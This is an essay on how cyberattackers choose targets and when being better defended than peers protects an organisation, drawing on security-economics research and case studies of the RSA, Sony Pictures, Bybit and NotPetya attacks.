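### Being hard to attack and being hard to find

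Most assets escape, in Herley's words, "not because they are impregnable, but because they are not targeted." Nothing is stolen from someone with better locks than the neighbours either, but that protection may disappear when the neighbours improve their own defences.

Visible locks next door can divert burglars to your house. But if attackers can't tell which targets are profitable, a neighbour who becomes harder to rob lowers the share of profitable targets. Attackers then have to be choosier, and some who would have attacked you no longer find it worthwhile. Hidden LoJack trackers protected cars that didn't have them in a similar way. Herley suggests that banks could deliberately create this effect with fake accounts that waste attackers' effort.

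People who are safe because nobody would profit from finding them may credit their own precautions. Someone with a weak password and £900 in the bank might go years without trouble, but the password has little to do with it. If criminals find a better way to identify such people, or a cheaper way to attack them, that person loses this protection even if their password stays the same.

Neither of these protections helps much against a scalable attack. Herley told a 2010 workshop that an attacker whose costs hardly rise with the number of victims should "attack everyone as often as possible" (Threatpost, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, 2010). A spammer sends you the message whether or not your neighbour has a worse filter. If your filter blocks it, the spammer loses almost nothing and sends your neighbour no more spam than before. The filter protects you only by stopping the message, which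 is absolute security, though often against a weak attack. Herley concludes that everyone needs to defend against scalable attacks.

An imperfect defence can be enough. A mass attack is conspicuous, so defenders notice it and respond, and competing criminals copy it until little money is left. Herley has also argued that independent attackers target the same victims, which lowers the return for each. But a low return may not stop them. He cites a measurement of spam advertising medicines in which about one message in 12.5 million succeeded.

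Mass attackers pass over some groups of people because they have to choose which software to attack. *A Model for Opportunistic Network Exploits* (Collins, Gates and Kataria, 2006) tested whether attackers favour software with more users by counting the worms that spread through file-sharing networks between 2003 and 2005. Networks with more users attracted more modified versions of existing worms, but not more new worms, and the pattern differed from one network to another. Using unpopular software may therefore help people avoid some attacks, but this evidence doesn't show that it helps them avoid many.

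Which flaws your software has seems to matter more than how your protection compares with other people's. Allodi's *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* analysed 75.7 million attacks that the security company Symantec recorded from 2009 to 2012, mostly on consumers' computers. For Windows, the top tenth of the 87 flaws that attackers used accounted for 96.5% of the attacks. Allodi tentatively suggests that, to save effort, attackers keep using whatever already works. Someone who had fixed those few flaws would have escaped nearly all the recorded attacks on Windows, however well protected other people were. But for browser plug-ins such as Flash, the top tenth of flaws accounted for only 31% of attacks.

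Many frauds are limited by a final step that is hard to scale. Criminals can steal passwords by the million, but they need a mule to move the money out of each account. A thief with more passwords than mules presumably starts with the accounts that hold the most money. The other account holders' passwords were stolen too, and they are safe only because the thief has more profitable victims.

### Who gets attacked

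The *2012 Data Breach Investigations Report*, published by the telecoms company Verizon, calls an attack opportunistic if the victim had a weakness that the attacker already knew how to exploit. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the victim first and then looks for a weakness. Of the breaches that Verizon's own investigators handled in 2011, 79% were opportunistic, 16% were targeted and 5% were unclear. The opportunistic share had been 83% the year before.

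Size made a large difference. Among organisations with at least 1,000 employees, half of the breaches were targeted and 35% were opportunistic. Smaller organisations made up 85% of the opportunistic victims, and nearly three-quarters of those victims were in retail, hotels or restaurants. Verizon attributes this to automated attacks that hit small businesses in large numbers, often through their payment tills. Targeted attacks were rarer but accounted for 63% of the stolen records. Verizon also says that most opportunistic criminals prefer a softer target of similar value, but these percentages can't confirm that because they cover only organisations that attackers got into.

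The percentages are also imprecise because they come from about 90 breaches, of which some 14 were targeted. In the following year's report, 75% of victims were picked for a known weakness, according to *Targets of Opportunity*, a blog post by the network security company F5. The drop from 79% would amount to only three or four breaches among Verizon's 90. According to Missouri State University's *One in five data breaches are the result of cyber espionage* (2013), the later report also attributed 20% of breaches to espionage by state-linked groups, and it was the first in the series to include such cases.

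Later reports sort breaches by motive instead. The 2022 edition of Verizon's *Results and Analysis* lists money as the most common motive in every year since 2015, with espionage second for years. Espionage did not appear in 2015, which Verizon thinks was quite likely due to which organisations had contributed cases. A figure that can go from 20% to nothing and back depending on who contributes data is a poor measure of how common spying is. Motive also doesn't match the older categories exactly, since a gang that wants money may study one company for weeks, and a spy may be content to breach any of several suppliers.

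*Why Them?*, a 2014 paper by Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues, studied how criminals who use the Zeus malware choose their targets. Zeus infects a customer's computer and waits until the customer visits a bank's website. It can then copy the password, or change the page so that it asks for a card's PIN or hides a fraudulent transfer. The criminals send the infected machines a configuration file that lists which websites to attack and how. *Why Them?* analysed about 11,000 of these files, which a Dutch security company had collected between 2009 and early 2013 using honeypots, computers that researchers leave open to attack in order to watch what attackers do.

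The files named 2,412 website domains, mostly banks and other financial firms as far as the researchers could tell. About 15% of the domains received 90% of the attacks. In the United States, only 175 of about 6,500 financial institutions appeared in the data, but these included 48 of the 50 largest. The other two used an outside company for online banking, and that company was on the list. A bank above a certain size was very likely to be a target, but beyond that point size explained little. The average number of criminal networks attacking one of the 50 largest banks ranged from under one to 20 a week.

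Zeus combined a scalable attack with a selective one. It could infect anyone's computer, but it stole money only if somebody had written code to target the victim's bank. A customer of a small bank could have an infected computer and lose no money, however weak their own or the bank's security, because too few victims used that bank to justify writing the code.

The attackers seem to have found good targets partly by trial and error. They tried an average of 119 new domains a month and dropped nearly half of all the domains within four weeks, while 88 domains remained under attack for the whole period. The number under attack stayed near 600 a month, even after the Zeus source code leaked in 2011 and anyone could use it for free. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues suspect that the supply of mules limited the number of targets, as Herley's account would suggest. *Configuring Zeus*, a post by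 Cambridge researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, suggests that the complexity of the configuration files was the limit. Hutchings and Clayton's study of criminal forums, also called *Configuring Zeus*, found that criminals shared, sold, stole and traded these files, so a bank could become a target because a file for it was already in circulation.

Warner (2014), in *Zeus Financial Crime Malware targets Credit Unions and smaller banks*, described a growing number of attacks on small banks. These attacks became worthwhile when criminals could deliver the malware to a particular bank's customers, or when many small banks used the same company's online platform, so that the same work could be used against all of them. Some small American banks may also be missing from the count of 175 because they used a shared platform.

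None of this shows whether better-protected banks sent attackers elsewhere. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues couldn't measure how hard each bank was to rob, and say it is unclear what besides size made some banks more attractive than others. Allodi's figures don't show this either, since he says they don't represent attackers who are after one particular target.

### Attackers who choose well

Herley limits his argument to crime for money and leaves others to work out who is most at risk from attackers with other motives. An attacker who wants embarrassment, revenge or secrets doesn't have to turn a break-in into cash, so getting a celebrity's password can be enough. Activist groups took 58% of all the data stolen in the breaches in Verizon's 2012 report, and Verizon noted with some alarm that they didn't choose victims by who had money or valuable information. Barry Ardolf spent weeks attacking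 his neighbours' WiFi, which someone seeking profit would have had no reason to do.

Bellovin's work suggests a different objection, that criminals who do want money are better at choosing targets than the density calculations imply. His CircleID column, *The Importance of Understanding Attacker Target Selection* (2021), says that attackers have outmanoeuvred defenders in this way for almost 30 years. In 1994 they put password-stealing programs on the main links of internet providers, which carried far more passwords than any ordinary site. Later they found the companies that process card payments, which most people didn't know existed. In 2021, attackers got into thousands of organisations through one software company, Kaseya. Ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's files and demand payment, have reportedly broken into insurers to find out which companies have cover and for how much. One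 gang attacked a company during the week it was moving its files and had no clean backups.

These cases fit Herley's formulas well enough. Being on an insurer's client list is the sort of sign that is hundreds of times more common among viable victims than among others, and an attacker who goes through a supplier with thousands of customers can spread weeks of careful work over all of them. But the cases call into question his expectation that good signs are hard to find. That expectation probably holds better for private individuals than for companies, since no insurer lists individuals' bank balances.

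Ransomware also weakens the argument that access is hard to turn into money. Most people's files are worth nothing to anyone else, so a thief would struggle to find a buyer, but a ransomware gang can sell them back to their owner. Herley mentioned ransomware in 2014 as a possible strategy that works best against people without good backups. By 2022, Verizon was finding it in almost 70% of breaches that involved malware. A company with no secrets and no valuable customers may still pay a great deal to get its accounts back, so more organisations are worth attacking than the price of stolen data would suggest.

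His cost assumptions may not last either. A university reading group in Dresden ended its slides on the 2010 paper by asking whether attackers could make non-scalable attacks scalable. Its example was a pornography site whose visitors solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, giving a criminal free human labour. Language models might provide such labour more generally, and *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) discusses how they could change what attackers can profit from. When Klara's hour per victim costs $7, almost nobody is worth attacking. If it cost a few cents, many more people would be, including those who had never needed a good password.

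## At what point does a target's value bring attackers who will not go elsewhere?

Suppose an attacker has time for one break-in this month. Two firms are each worth $100,000 to him, and breaking into either would cost him $20,000 in time, tools and risk. (These figures are invented.) He would make $80,000 from either firm, so he has no reason to prefer one. If the first firm then improves its defences so that a break-in costs $21,000, he would make only $79,000 there, so he would attack the second firm instead.

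Now suppose the first firm is worth $50 million to him, perhaps because it owns a drug formula that a competitor would buy. He can still make $80,000 from the neighbour, so he will go there only if breaking into the first firm would cost him more than $49.92 million. With no neighbour, it would have to cost more than $50 million to deter him. The neighbour therefore reduces the cost needed to deter him by 0.16%. When the first firm was worth $100,000, the same neighbour reduced that cost by 80%, from $100,000 to $20,000.

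As before, let $G_j$ be what the attacker expects to gain from defender $j$ and $C_j$ what the attack costs him. Let $\pi$ be the profit he could make from his best alternative. He leaves $j$ alone if

$$C_j > G_j - \pi.$$

If $\pi$ is nearly as large as $G_j$, a little protection is enough to deter the attacker, which is relative security. If nobody else is worth attacking, $\pi$ is zero, and only a cost above $G_j$ will deter him, which is absolute security. Relative and absolute security are therefore the two ends of one scale, and a defender's place on it depends on the value of the attacker's next-best target.

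No single value, then, marks the point where attackers stop going elsewhere. A firm that would cost this attacker $1 million to break into is safe from him as long as it is worth less than $1.08 million to him. If its value rises above that, he will attack it, even though neither firm's defences have changed. But if several other firms own formulas worth $50 million and would cost only $20,000 to break into, the first firm again needs only enough protection to make a break-in cost $21,000. Even a very valuable target can stay safe by being slightly better protected than its neighbours, if they are just as valuable.

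The attacker would take another firm's $50 million formula instead, so he is opportunistic by the definition given earlier. But when no other firm has one, he behaves just as a targeted attacker would, and the formula's owner could not tell the difference.

### What relative security needs

Relative security works only if there are other targets worth attacking, the attacker can't attack everyone, he can see the victim's protection, he loses something when an attempt fails, and the victim is not a way into somewhere more valuable.

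Skyscrapers show why the value of other targets matters. In *Choosing What to Protect*, a report on defending against terrorists, Bier (2005) imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only those with more than 100 storeys get it. If terrorists are willing to attack a 99-storey building instead, the technology protects the owners of the tallest buildings but does almost nothing for the public. If they want to attack only a few "signature" buildings, protecting those may remove the threat.

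Whether an attacker can rob everyone depends on how he works. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) studies a thief who has found an unreported flaw in software that many organisations use. A *serial* thief robs one after another until the police catch him or someone discovers the flaw and the software's maker fixes it. If he makes $80,000 per theft on average, and each theft has a 10% chance of exposing the flaw, the flaw is worth $800,000 to him. If the chance of exposure doubles, it is worth only $400,000. With the 10% chance, he has about a 39% chance of reaching the tenth firm in his queue before someone exposes the flaw, and about a 14% chance of reaching the twentieth. Schechter and Smith suggest that firms can move down the queue by becoming known for sharing what they learn from attacks, because a thief who robs such a firm is more likely to be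 caught later.

A *parallel* thief automates the attack and robs many firms at once, before anyone can fix the flaw, so a firm cannot rely on others being robbed first. But in Schechter and Smith's model, a single victim who catches him can make him lose all the loot, so each extra victim adds risk. If each of 10,000 identical firms adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of losing everything, he does best by robbing 500 of them, which leaves him an even chance of keeping the proceeds. He would skip a firm twice as likely as the others to expose him unless it held at least about twice as much loot. If extra victims added no risk, he would rob all 10,000, and only absolute security would help, as with Herley's scalable attacks.

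Protection also diverts an attacker only if he notices it in time. Suppose the first firm's extra protection, which adds $1,000 to his costs, is hidden, and he discovers it after spending $20,000 on getting in. Starting again at a neighbouring firm would cost another $20,000, while finishing the attack costs $1,000, so he stays. By then, the hidden protection would have to cost him more than $20,000 to send him away.

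*Understanding and influencing attackers' decisions* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2006) compares attackers who know how secure each target is with attackers who don't. When attackers know and can switch targets, the same security measure protects its owner better, because they also put more of their effort into weaker systems. This is Shavell's diversion effect applied to computers. Well-protected organisations therefore have more reason than weak ones to reveal their security. *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2009) found that well-protected targets can deter attackers by signalling how strong their defences are. This applies to attackers who want money, and presumably only if weak organisations can't send the same signal, as car owners without alarms could with Shavell's stickers.

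An attacker who loses nothing by failing can try every target instead of comparing them. For *Choice and Chance*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2009) interviewed 30 security staff about why some organisations suffer more attacks than others. One said of automated attacks that "there is no reason not to try all at once." Ransbotham and Mitra then analysed a year of alerts from 2006, recorded by a security company's sensors at 821 client firms. They put the untargeted share of attacks at 98%, but the counts they report for targeted and untargeted alerts imply about 83%.

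Ransbotham and Mitra's main finding is that untargeted attacks can become targeted ones. An attacker scans huge numbers of addresses for openings, which takes almost no effort, and then chooses targets from the weak firms he finds. Firms received more targeted probes on days when they were scanned more. Ransbotham and Mitra interpret this as about 5% of scans turning into targeted probes, but their regression supports only the much weaker claim that 10% more scans went with about 0.5% more probes. That result still fits an attack whose first stage takes little effort and whose second takes much more. Every firm has to withstand the scan, but a firm that shows fewer weaknesses than others is less likely to get an attacker's personal attention.

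Finally, a modest firm may be the way into a valuable one. Suppose that breaking into the firm with the drug formula would cost $60 million from the outside, which is more than the formula is worth, but only $5 million from inside a supplier's network. The supplier's own property is worth $100,000, but getting into its network is now worth about $45 million to the attacker, and he won't switch to a weakly defended supplier that lacks the same connection. The supplier's managers may not know that their firm has become so valuable to him. The password thieves in Bellovin's column chose the main links of internet providers for a similar reason.

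### When the neighbours improve too

After the first firm raises the cost of a break-in to $21,000, the attacker robs the second firm. The second firm then raises its cost to $22,000, and the first goes to $23,000. As long as either firm costs less than $100,000 to break into, the attacker still robs one of them every month, and their spending only decides which. The race can end with both firms above $100,000, which gives each absolute security against him, though neither planned it. It can also end when one firm decides that being robbed is cheaper than spending more on security.

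In *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) analysed this as the "weakest target" game, in which the attacker always succeeds against the least protected player and leaves the others alone. The players never settle on fixed levels of protection, as in Shavell's case of thieves who make no mistakes.

Players can also "self-insure", for example by keeping backups, which makes an attack less harmful but no less likely. If full self-insurance costs half of what a player expects to lose in an attack, each player in a two-player version of the model self-insures half the time. With eleven players, each does so only about 7% of the time, because having more neighbours makes it more tempting to spend a little on protection and bet that somebody else will be the weakest.

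The race leads to safety only if protection can stop the attack and costs no more than self-insurance. In that case, the only stable set of fixed choices is for everyone to protect themselves fully, and the attacker succeeds against nobody. If such protection costs more than self-insurance, no set of fixed choices is stable.

Bier finds that owners who each protect one site spend more in total than a single owner of all the sites would, much as Shavell's households can overspend on bars. The gap is largest when there are very many identical sites and the defender has no idea which one the attacker prefers. Each site is so unlikely to be attacked that a single owner would protect none, but separate owners may still each pay to make their site slightly less attractive than the rest. Their total spending can grow without limit as the number of sites rises.

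Improving your defences can also make you more valuable. If the first firm's reputation for security attracts customers and raises its value to the attacker from $100,000 to $102,000, he would make $81,000 there, so he comes back. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) models this as a game between two rival platforms, their users and the hackers who choose which platform to attack. Users prefer a platform that many others use, as with office software. In Arce's results, the rivals raise their defences together, and a platform with better security gains users. Hackers then target the larger platform more, whatever its defences. More security can therefore both discourage and encourage attacks on the same platform. Arce works out the direction of these responses but not their size, so the results don't show how often better security would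 attract more attacks than it deters.

Bier reports a similar argument about cities by the economists Nathaniel Keohane and Richard Zeckhauser. Protecting New York makes more people want to be there, which makes it a better target. Under strong assumptions, people end up exactly as badly off as before.

### When the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants

The firm knew that its drug formula was worth $50 million to the attacker, but most defenders have to guess. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) presents the model that Bier's report summarises. A defender with several sites first decides how well to protect each one. The attacker sees these defences and attacks the site where the value to him multiplied by the chance of success is highest. Only he knows those values, so the defender has to assign probabilities to them.

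Suppose one site is worth 500 times as much to an attacker as its neighbour, and an attack on the neighbour would succeed half the time. The attacker will prefer the neighbour only if an attack on the valuable site would succeed less than once in 1,000 tries.

An attacker may value targets quite differently from the defender. Bier mentions a suggestion that al-Qaeda would prefer targets that people in the Middle East would recognise. If so, the Sleeping Beauty Castle at Disneyland might attract it far more than the damage from an attack would suggest. A company that estimates its risk from the replacement cost of its property could similarly misjudge how attractive it is to attackers.

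Under this kind of uncertainty, a site can be too secure. If an unimportant site is nearly impossible to attack, the attacker will choose another, which may matter far more to the defender. The defender may then do better to weaken the unimportant site, even if nothing can be done to strengthen the other. Bier uses this argument to criticise American counterterrorism grants, which guaranteed every state a minimum share, so that Wyoming received more per person than New York.

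In the model, announcing defences is also better than hiding them, since an attacker who knows that the most valuable sites are well protected may choose a less damaging one. Air marshals are an exception. A marshal can't be split between flights, so a government with too few for every plane does better to hide which flights have one.

In an extension of the model, the attacker can also do nothing. He attacks only if his expected gain is greater than $K$, the value of everything he would lose by attacking. These losses include retaliation, foreign aid and the chance to attack someone else, so $K$ includes what $\pi$ represented in the example of the two firms. A defender with no substitutes nearby can still try to raise $K$ through diplomacy or a credible threat of punishment. At first, raising $K$ makes defences more worthwhile, because they can then be enough to deter an attacker. Once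 $K$ is high, attacks are unlikely anyway, and additional defences are mostly wasted. This is why countries spend little on defending themselves against their allies.

In another paper called *Choosing what to protect*, Hausken (2014) points out that Bier and colleagues leave out how much effort the attacker makes. In Hausken's model, the chance of success depends on the effort of both sides. This matters most for valuable targets, because an attacker who stands to gain $50 million can afford to answer a better defence with a better attack. For the two firms, $C_j$ is the cost of the cheapest attack that would work, and a rich attacker can pay for a more expensive one than the defender planned for.

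### Hatred, pride and orders

All these calculations depend on the attacker weighing gains against losses. Schechter and Smith assume that thieves don't attack when they expect to lose money, but say that terrorists may. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, describe the usual assumption that terrorists are rational as limiting, and model a government facing attackers who are only partly strategic. Defences won't divert an attacker who picks a building for what it symbolises without considering how well it is protected.

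Good defences attract some attackers. Ransbotham and Mitra read more than 150 postings in online hacker groups to learn why people attack particular systems. Besides money, the motives they found included revenge and the prestige of breaking into something famous or difficult. One person wrote, "A real hacker will be tempted by the most impenetrable sites". Anonymous boasts are weak evidence of what people do, and Ransbotham and Mitra had no measure of how attractive each firm was, so they couldn't check whether famous firms drew more deliberate attacks. Bier and colleagues leave such people out of their model, which assumes that an attacker's values don't depend on the defences he sees. In the example of the two firms, if every $1,000 of extra difficulty gave an attacker $1,500 worth of satisfaction, each improvement in a firm's defences would make him keener to attack it.

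An attacker driven by hatred may still accept a substitute target. If he hates a country, he can attack any of its embassies, so he may move on to another when one is well guarded. But an attacker who hates one neighbour, as Barry Ardolf did, has no substitute.

People who attack under orders may have no choice of victim. An intelligence officer told to copy one ministry's messages can't hand in another ministry's instead, even if they were easier to get. Models of this kind of attack often leave the neighbours out. *FlipThem* (2014) describes one attacker and one defender who fight over control of a single system made up of several resources, such as computers. In one version the attacker has to take over all of them, and in the other taking over any one is enough. In the second version the attacker can choose between targets, but they all belong to the same victim, so better protection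 on one computer sends him to another of that victim's computers.

The officer's government pays for the operation, and what it will spend on one ministry's messages may have little to do with what anyone would pay for them. The defender can still write down $C_j > G_j$, but has no reliable way to estimate $G_j$, which may change suddenly if relations between the two countries break down.

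## What happens to well-defended organisations that someone wants in particular?

American officials blamed China for the break-in at the security company RSA in 2011, North Korea for the attacks on Sony Pictures in 2014 and the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, and Russia for NotPetya, a destructive program that spread worldwide in 2017. Only Sony's attackers clearly fit the definition of a targeted attacker. RSA's attackers wanted secrets that belonged to its customers, Bybit's wanted money, and NotPetya's creators apparently had no interest in most of the foreign firms they damaged. Yet none of these victims had much to gain from being safer than its peers, for a different reason in each case.

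### The company that made the keys

RSA sold SecurID, a small token that helps employees prove who they are when they log in to their company's network. Companies were using about 40 million of these tokens. In March 2011, RSA admitted in an open letter that an intruder had taken information about SecurID. RSA said it was confident that this would not allow a direct attack on any customer, but warned that it could help with "a broader attack".

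The broader attack came within weeks. Lockheed Martin, the American weapons maker, found an intruder on its network on 21 May. According to Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin*, the same people had broken into RSA and then one of Lockheed's suppliers before using the stolen RSA data to log in to Lockheed as a legitimate user. RSA confirmed in June that its data had been used in the attack. In a letter reprinted in Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011), RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, wrote that the thieves had most likely been after defence secrets rather than money or publicity.

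RSA was therefore a stepping stone, like the supplier that became worth $45 million to an attacker because its network led to the drug formula. The attackers could not have switched to a rival token maker with weaker defences, because its secrets would not have got them into Lockheed's network. RSA was valuable to them because of its customers, and it could hardly have made itself less attractive without losing those customers.

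General Keith Alexander, then head of US Cyber Command, also rated RSA highly. At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012), he cited the theft as an example of Chinese espionage, called RSA "one of the best" and concluded that attackers who could do this to RSA could do it to most companies. He was arguing for new security laws at the time and did not compare RSA with other security firms. In his written evidence, *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander* (Alexander, 2012), he added that some attackers were paying particular attention to companies that make security products. In 2011 they had also hit American and European issuers of digital certificates, which computers use to check that a website is genuine.

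It is less clear whether the attackers wanted Lockheed in particular. Executives at L-3, another defence contractor, also reported an attack with cloned SecurID credentials, according to eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*, though RSA had confirmed only the one on Lockheed. A spy looking for any American weapons secrets may accept one contractor in place of another, so a contractor could gain something from being the hardest to enter. But the plans of the Joint Strike Fighter, a Lockheed aircraft, can only be stolen from Lockheed or a company that works on it. Nobody has published enough about the attackers' orders to tell which kind of spy they were.

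### A film studio and a hardware chain

In November 2014, a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace stole confidential data from Sony Pictures and disabled thousands of its computers. Sony had to take its whole network offline. The following month, the FBI blamed North Korea, partly because the malware shared code with earlier North Korean programs and contacted internet addresses that North Korea had used before (U.S. Department of Justice, *Update in Sony Investigation*).

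Four years later, American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks* describes it as retaliation for *The Interview*, a comedy in which North Korea's leader is assassinated. No court had tested these allegations when the department announced them.

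No other studio had made The Interview, so the attackers had no substitute for Sony. The same group sent malicious emails to a cinema chain and to a British company making a series about a nuclear scientist held prisoner in North Korea, but it targeted them in addition to Sony. A studio with no film about North Korea had not angered the group, however poor its security, so Sony could not have diverted the attack to Universal by having better security.

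Sony was not well defended, either. Schneier called its security subpar, and thought it had left too much information exposed and noticed the intruders too slowly. He later added a note to the essay saying that Sony had been breached more than 50 times in 15 years. Hackers had also disliked the company since 2005, when it put malicious software on music CDs to prevent copying. Better security might well have limited the damage by making Sony harder for North Korea to attack, but being more secure than other studios would have given it no extra protection.

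Home Depot's attackers wanted card numbers, which any large retailer holds, and Schneier puts them in the same class as those who broke into the retailer Target and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The profit from their best alternative, $\pi$, was nearly as large as their gain from Home Depot, $G_j$, so a modest rise in the cost of breaking in could have been enough to send them elsewhere. Schneier infers from their motive that they would have moved on, but nobody can check this. The Mexican car thefts and Italian bank robberies are better evidence that thieves switch between close substitutes, though only some of the crime moved in those cases.

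### One and a half billion dollars

On about 21 February 2025, thieves took roughly $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The FBI calls the thieves TraderTraitor. It had been following them since 2022 because of their attacks on blockchain companies, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge*.

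The thieves reached Bybit through a supplier, Safe, by planting malicious code in the software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the employees realised something was wrong only after they had sent the money to addresses set by the code. A customer comparing exchanges by how well each guarded its own computers would have missed this risk.

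These attackers were opportunistic by our earlier definition, since coins from another exchange would have served just as well. North Korean hackers had previously targeted banks opportunistically too. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Park's group took $81 million from Bangladesh Bank in 2016, got into several other banks between 2015 and 2018, and tried to steal at least $1 billion in all.

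Relative security failed here because the prize, about $1.5 billion, was so large. Suppose the next-best exchange would have brought the thieves a profit of $500 million (an invented figure). If they had time for only one theft, Bybit would have been safe only if robbing it cost more than $1 billion. If another exchange had been equally rich but weaker, a little extra protection might have been enough. But a unit that works for years can rob Bybit in February and the other exchange in June, so the other exchange would at best have delayed the theft from Bybit by a few months.

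The thieves probably gained much less than $1.5 billion. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, which is why criminals need mules, but nobody can ordinarily reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. But the thieves still have to turn the cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Within days, they had converted some of it to Bitcoin and spread it over thousands of addresses. The FBI published 51 addresses linked to the theft and asked exchanges and other companies to block transactions with them.

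### Victims whom nobody had chosen

*When Obscurity Is Not a Defense* (McNeil, 2018) reports that the American and British governments attributed NotPetya to Russia, whose aim was to destabilise Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors. The program spread beyond Ukraine to businesses around the world, including the Danish shipping group Maersk and the law firm DLA Piper.

Nobody chose to attack Maersk, so having better defences than other shipping companies would not have led an attacker to choose one of them instead. A program that copies itself can try every machine it reaches, and it doesn't stop after finding an easier one. Being safer than others helps when an attacker can take only a limited number of victims, and here there was no such limit. Ukrainian ministries had an enemy who wanted to hurt them in particular, while Maersk only had to be reachable from an infected network,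 but both needed defences that could stop the program.

WannaCry, a worm that locked victims' files for ransom, had done something similar a month earlier. It infected hundreds of thousands of computers and badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service. American prosecutors attribute it to the group they accuse of attacking Sony and Bangladesh Bank. If they are right, the same group attacked a studio out of anger and banks for money, and disrupted hospitals because its worm happened to reach them.

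McNeil's third example combines the two methods. In 2017, an attacker who appeared to be spying on 12 technology companies put malicious code into an update of CCleaner, a popular privacy tool. The update reached about 2.27 million users' systems, but the attacker sent the second, more serious stage to only a few. The article's main advice, from a law firm that helps companies after breaches, is that a business shouldn't take several quiet years as proof that nobody wants to attack it.

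### When one way in is closed

Except for the worms, these attacks took patience. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a Lockheed Martin paper, describes opponents whose campaigns last several years. Coviello's *Written Testimony* (2011) to a congressional committee says that government-backed attackers sometimes gather information for months before they begin, and use social media to find out which employees have access to what they want. Once inside, they go quiet, set up a second way in, and watch how the defenders respond so that they can adjust. In the case against Park, *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018) dates the offences from no later than 2 September 2014, nearly three months before Sony confirmed the attack.

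Lockheed's attackers kept looking for ways in instead of moving on to an easier target, first through the maker of its login tokens and then through a supplier. TaoSecurity's *You Down with APT?*, a 2009 blog post, quotes the security chief of Northrop Grumman, another weapons maker, on attackers who are "not giving up in that mission". It also quotes the security company Mandiant, which found that such intruders bring better tools as the victim gets better at responding. Hausken's model predicts this for an attacker who has a lot to gain.

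Attackers may also repeat a method that has worked. In late 2010, according to Alexander, intruders got into several US Defense Department networks by sending employees links that exploited a flaw in Adobe's software. A year later, attackers used another newly discovered Adobe flaw against the department in the same way. By then the department was ready, and Alexander said it lost no files.

Lockheed defeated one attacker but still faced others. In 2016 and 2017, Park's group sent malicious emails to several American defence contractors, often posing as recruiters from rival firms. Some mentioned THAAD, a missile defence system deployed in South Korea, for which Lockheed is the main contractor. All the attempts on Lockheed failed.

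Attackers got in mostly through people or suppliers. Those who attacked Sony and Bangladesh Bank sent malware to employees. Coviello told the committee that organisations can't prevent everyone connected with them from making mistakes, and should assume that an intruder will probably get in. Suppliers add more people who can make mistakes, and the victim usually has no say over how careful they are. Breaching RSA, Safe and the makers of CCleaner gave attackers a way to reach customers who might have been much harder to attack directly.

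### "Extremely sophisticated"

The word "targeted" comes mostly from victims, who have reasons to use it. RSA, a subsidiary of EMC, called the attack on it "extremely sophisticated" and classed it as an advanced persistent threat. A year earlier, Google had called an attack on itself "sophisticated and highly targeted". Carr (2011), in *EMC and Google Lawyers Walked Into A Bar*, points out that both companies began their announcements by saying that large or well-known organisations are attacked all the time. In his view, a company that has to report a serious breach first tries to limit the damage. Customers are more likely to forgive a company breached by a spy agency than one breached because an employee opened a malicious attachment.

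Schneier called RSA's letter corporate spin, "as short on details as it is long on reassurances". Krebs (2011), a computer crime journalist, described APT as the security industry's shorthand for "We're pretty sure it came from China."

People who sell or run defences benefit from the word too. Coviello told Congress that many common security products were out of date and that the government should buy more advanced ones from industry. He may have been right about the products, but his company stood to gain if the government took his advice.

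The sceptics have good grounds for saying that many of these attacks begin in ordinary ways. Mandiant, which made the APT label a large part of its business, wrote that the attacks are "not very different from any other intruder", except in perseverance and resources. Coviello said that even government attackers may start with rudimentary malware and the same tools as everyone else. The SC Media column that compared companies to divers advises them to forget the "APT hysteria" and check that they know what they need to protect, where it is, and whether their employees know what to do. Such measures would have helped Sony, which left information where intruders could easily find it, and might stop many attacks that victims describe as unstoppable.

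Some attacks that victims call targeted may also have been opportunistic. In October 2011, Schneier passed on an analysis by Krebs suggesting that the attack on RSA had compromised some 760 organisations, including Google, Facebook, eBay and the US tax authority. An attacker who breaks into hundreds of organisations and then concentrates on the useful ones is more like Ransbotham and Mitra's scanning attackers than the painting thief. If RSA's attackers worked this way, RSA might have escaped their notice had it been better defended.

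Some evidence, though, suggests that the data was stolen for a specific purpose. Days after RSA's announcement, Schneier said that ordinary criminals would sell the data and the results would soon be obvious, but that if a sophisticated organisation had taken it, there would be little sign of widespread use. By October, Coviello knew of only one organisation where the stolen data had played a part in an attack, and it reported that the attack had failed. In his June letter, he identified Lockheed as the one confirmed case. Alexander, however, said the following March that intruders had breached the systems of "some non-DoD users" soon after the theft. Even if he was right, there was nothing like a general sale.

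The dispute is mostly about attackers' skill, which has little to do with whether they will accept another victim, as Barry Ardolf showed. If a government's spies send a crude email to Lockheed, a well-trained employee will ignore it, but the spies may then write a better one or try a supplier, so the company still has to be ready for the next attempt. Basic measures are worth having because they block the easiest ways in, whatever other companies do.

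### Attacks that failed

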